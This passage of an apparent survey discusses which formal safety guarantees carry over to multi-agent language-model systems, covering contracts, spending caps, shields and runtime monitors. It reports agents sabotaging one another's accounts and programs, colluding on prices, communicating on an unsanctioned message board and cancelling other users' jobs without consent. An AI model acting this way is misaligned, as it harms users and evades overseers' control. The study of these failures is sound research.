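Even a stable response may be of little use for predicting how people behave. El and colleagues warn against applying their results to human communities. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) gave people and language models the same choices and found that the models needed less social encouragement to adopt something. In simulated mixed networks, adoption rose with the proportion of AI agents. A language model's response is therefore a poor substitute for a person's, and predicting a mixed population requires measuring both.

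Finally, sampling can miss rare behaviour. If a model never shares a post in 200 queries, the true probability could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Among 1,000 agents that each decide once, that would mean about 15 sharers, nearly as many as the 16 seeds that were enough to start the large cascade about guns. Small errors matter most near a tipping point, where, in Baumann and Starnini's theory, the cascade amplifies them. More queries would narrow the uncertainty, but no finite number could establish that an agent never takes a particular action, which is what a safety property requires. The measurements must also be repeated whenever the developer updates the model or someone changes the prompt.

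## Which guarantees carry over to deployed AI agents

Measurements of how language models respond can predict what a population of them will probably do, but a guarantee must hold in every run. To cover every run, the proofs about robots, cars and routers rely on up to five assumptions: every agent follows a fixed rule that the prover knows, the agents are identical, the prover knows who can influence whom, each agent can take only certain actions, and faults occur independently. All five are doubtful for deployed AI agents, but few proofs need all of them, so some guarantees still hold.

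### A rule that nobody wrote

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model agents, unlike classic software agents, have no explicitly programmed rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and stores its state. The harness may adapt the agent's behaviour in response to feedback, so a proof about the agent may later stop applying.

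Some proofs require only that each agent's rule stay within certain limits. For example, a group's range of values never grows if each agent always chooses a value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood. A language model could make that choice if software rejected every value outside the interval, and the proof would hold even if nobody understood how the model chose.

Without such a limit, behaviour can change with an agent's place in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000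 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the coders couldn't message one another. Over about 30 runs of each set-up, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the second job, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.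 So neither testing a model alone nor testing a team of its copies on a different job reveals how the team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders kept to their own modules, so teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed the missed patients or tried to fix the problem. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better after controlling for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours, and it is much weaker for the recommender.

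Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one coder the authority to change any file to meet it. This makes a safe result more likely, but the result still depends on how the manager and that coder behave.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Counting abstractions and cutoffs work because the agents are identical, but deployed copies of one language model usually have different prompts, memories and tools, so swapping two of them changes the system. They can still be similar enough to fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a game at the same moment, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents competing for a system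 of limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Similar agents can also waste capacity by all reaching the same sensible conclusion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. If every agent chooses A after learning that it has just completed a job, they complete six jobs and leave B unused. If each agent instead chose A with probability 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average, and a central scheduler could complete eight. Like the two robots that can't be sure to meet, these agents need either randomness or some difference between them. A language model can supply randomness only if its answers vary.

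Shared mistakes make redundancy much less valuable. Suppose one agent overlooks 10 per cent of errors. Only 0.1 per cent would get past three independent checkers. But if half of the errors the agent overlooks are missed by every copy of the model, three copies still overlook just over 5 per cent of all errors, and a hundred copies do hardly any better. The filter that protects averaging from a limited number of hostile agents has a similar weakness, because a malicious message that subverts one copy of a model may subvert every copy that reads it.

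### Channels and actions missing from the model

A proof that depends on which agents are neighbours needs a complete list of the ways agents can influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by an outside evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

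Removing direct communication channels may not stop agents from coordinating. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In a proof, a channel therefore includes anything that one agent can change and another can read.

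The list of actions can be incomplete too. The robots in earlier proofs can move, turn or signal, but none can rewrite another's rule. An agent with administrator access to a computer can come close to doing that. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An agent that has lost its access but keeps sending messages would also be a partial failure, like the stuck robots that held back their swarm.

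### Teams that do less as they grow

Proofs for any number of agents usually assume that an agent's rule doesn't depend on the size of the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found signs that it does. They studied 77 scenarios, across four settings, in which people share something scarce. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

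In the first setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for AI jobs. In the second, programmers' agents competed to get their changes tested and merged before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Success there meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who lost a slot. The table gives the success rate for the clinic and, for the other two settings, the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible.

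| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging code | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

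With the shared budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. The result still casts doubt on using emergence thresholds for such agents, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio's procedure relies on a larger swarm being able to do everything a smaller one can. If agents are less likely to act when more of them are present, adding one can remove behaviour that the smaller group had.

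GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Better instructions can close the gap. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to accept nothing less than a same-day visit for an urgent patient, to act on information that arrived through other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. The improvement lasts only as long as the agents follow the instructions.

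### Limits that hold whatever the agents decide

Another kind of guarantee comes from the agents' surroundings. Suppose a payment service gives each of 1,000 agents a limit of $50 a day and refuses any payment that would exceed it. Each agent's daily total starts at zero, and no accepted payment takes it above $50. "This agent has spent at most $50 today" is therefore an invariant, and the group can't spend more than $50,000 in a day. The proof doesn't depend on how the agents make decisions, so it holds for any model and any prompt, even if the agents conspire or all fail at once.

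The premises now concern the service. The agents must have no other way to pay and no way to open extra accounts. The service must also process each agent's payments one at a time. Otherwise, if an agent has spent $30 and sends two $20 payments together, the service could check both against the old total and accept both, bringing the agent's spending to $70.

The cap doesn't stop all 1,000 agents from buying the same thing at once. If each spends its $50 on the same product, a shop with stock for a hundred orders receives a thousand. A limit on orders per product would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the problem. The cap also doesn't ensure that agents buy what their users need, since a service that refused every payment would still comply with the cap. The cap guarantees a safety property, as barrier functions do for robots, but liveness still depends on the agents' choices.

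Paliskara and colleagues tested both written instructions and an enforced limit on agents placing group orders. An agent could check out before reading a message with another user's request, such as one for only a side dish. House rules against checking out early and overriding others helped Claude teams somewhat, but agents continued to override one another. The researchers then made the platform block checkout until the agent had read all its messages. In reruns of cases that had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73.1 per cent of the time with the block and 45.5 per cent without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3 and 30.3 per cent.

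The block guarantees that a pending request reaches the agent before checkout, but it can't guarantee that the agent will honour it. More than a quarter of the Opus 5 reruns still failed.

### Promises that depend on other promises

When different people build and check the parts of a large system, assume–guarantee reasoning can combine their checks. Each part has a contract that states what it must guarantee and what it assumes about the other parts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent must keep every refund within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the agent is proved to meet this contract and the service is separately proved to supply valid authorisations, then no refund exceeds its limit.

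This works because the agent relies on the service but the service doesn't rely on the agent. The Gao–Rexford proof has the same one-way structure, since it shows networks settling in order from customers to providers. Circular assumptions are more dangerous. Suppose a buyer's agent promises to pay eventually if the goods arrive, and a seller's agent promises to ship eventually if the payment arrives. If neither acts, the trade never happens, even though both have kept their promises.

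Circular promises can still prove safety if they depend only on past behaviour. Suppose two agents start within their own halves of a shared disk, and each promises to stay there at the next step if the other has stayed in its half so far. If either ever strayed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both agents would have stayed in their halves until then, so both promises would apply at that step and rule out straying. So neither agent ever strays. The argument doesn't help with the trade, because an agent that never pays doesn't break its promise to pay "eventually" at any particular step.

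*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) checks a set of mutually dependent safety promises all at once. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Neither agent may ever choose 1 if each has to be safe whatever the other does, but agent 1 can choose freely if agent 2 promises always to choose 0.

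For larger problems, a program carries out a search:

1. It lists every state of a finite model and removes those in which an agent has already broken its promise.
2. For each remaining state, it looks for a menu of actions for every agent such that all combinations of choices lead to states still on the list. If it finds none, it removes the state.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

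If the starting state survives, the group stays safe as long as every agent chooses from its own menu of allowed actions. The agents don't need to communicate if each can work out its menu from what it observes. Software blocks all other actions, so safety doesn't depend on what the agents have learned to prefer.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In three of them, restricting each agent separately could not enforce the safety requirement. In one of these, an agent must cross a room through two doors, which two other agents hold open by standing on plates. Without promises, the first agent has to stay out of the doorways in case the others leave. If both promise to stay on their plates until the first agent reaches the goal, it can cross. The method covers only safety properties, and because it lists joint states, it faces the same state explosion as model checking.

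### Two obedient agents and a leak

Together, the promises must also guarantee the property people care about. Suppose a hospital forbids its agents to send out any file that contains both names and diagnoses. One agent sends a contractor a list of names and appointment times, and another sends the same contractor a list of diagnoses and appointment times. Both agents obeyed the rule, but the contractor can match the times and learn who has which illness. Letting only one of the agents release appointment times would prevent this particular leak.

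Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. The proof uses a three-item model consisting of two capabilities and a forbidden outcome that requires both. An agent with only one capability is safe, but two agents with different capabilities can together reach the forbidden outcome. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that the safety of individual agents doesn't guarantee the safety of the system.

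Despite these results, it is still possible to check the combination. In Spera's model, agents never lose a capability, so a program can pool everything the agents can do, use a list of dependencies to add whatever those capabilities jointly make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the list. Compiling the list is harder. If nobody notices that appointment times link the hospital's two files, the program will wrongly report that the agents are safe.

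Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. Many are harmless, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents are unsafe together. But it suggests that checks that follow one dependency at a time would miss a lot. Spera works for a company and has filed for a patent on the method.

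### Contracts for language-model agents

Software can check some guarantees while a language-model agent is working. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compares the agent's tool calls with assumptions and guarantees written in temporal logic. A refund above the limit immediately violates a safety guarantee. A liveness guarantee, such as "every request eventually gets a response", counts as "active" while a response is pending, so the monitor can't report a violation just because the agent is slow.

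*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) attaches the guarantees to the tools, so they hold for every agent that uses those tools. It gives conditions under which modules with proven guarantees combine into a larger module with guarantees of the same form. The proofs also record the conditions they depend on, so if a payment provider changes its access policy, a designer can trace which contracts relied on the old one.

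Contracts on tools can't cover everything an agent does. An agent that misleads a customer in conversation may never make a forbidden tool call.

### Proofs, institutions or a new theory

Researchers disagree about how far to pursue guarantees of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers build a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system will act, specify which effects are acceptable, and supply a checkable proof that the system stays within the specification. The proof may be absolute or may bound the probability of failure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further, arguing that deploying language-model agents safely requires probabilistic assume–guarantee reasoning.

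Probabilistic guarantees can be combined even when faults aren't independent. If each of 20 agents violates its guarantee on a given day with probability at most 0.1 per cent, the chance that any of them does so is at most 2 per cent, however strongly their failures are linked. For 1,000 agents the bound rises to 100 per cent, which is uninformative. To bring it down to 1 per cent, each agent would have to fail at most once in 100,000 days. Showing this by testing alone, at the 95 per cent confidence level, would take about 300,000 simulated days without a failure. Large populations therefore need either proofs about each agent or limits built into their surroundings.

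The main weakness of the approach is that a proof guarantees only what its specification states. A correct proof that both hospital agents obeyed the rule would not have prevented the contractor from learning the diagnoses.

Other researchers put more weight on the markets and institutions in which agents meet. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues discuss auctions for dividing resources among agents and infrastructure for holding agents accountable. Anthropic argues that human societies manage misplaced trust through institutions. For example, people who manipulate others risk their reputations, and courts discount testimony from interested parties. But agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

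Institutions such as markets suit agents whose users want different things, because those users may never agree on a single specification. But markets work well only if sellers compete, and Anthropic's pricing agents colluded. A designer could hide each seller's prices from the others or raise prices when demand surges, but copies of one model might still respond in unison, for instance by waiting for the same lower price.

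In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) think new theory is needed to understand groups of language models. Much existing theory concerns agents that start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error, but language models start with knowledge and social assumptions from their training, then adapt to what other agents write. To study how these two influences interact, the researchers propose using methods for identifying causes, measures of how information spreads, and a "sociology of machines" that doesn't assume agents behave like people.

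The sepsis experiment supports them, since the same model behaved very differently alone and in a team. Bădică and colleagues are more cautious, warning that researchers who ignore decades of work on multi-agent systems risk "reinventing the wheel". Older methods can still handle the spending cap, for example, because its invariant requires no theory of how language models behave. New theory would be most useful for predicting results that no outside limit can guarantee, such as whether any agent on a team will test the finished program.
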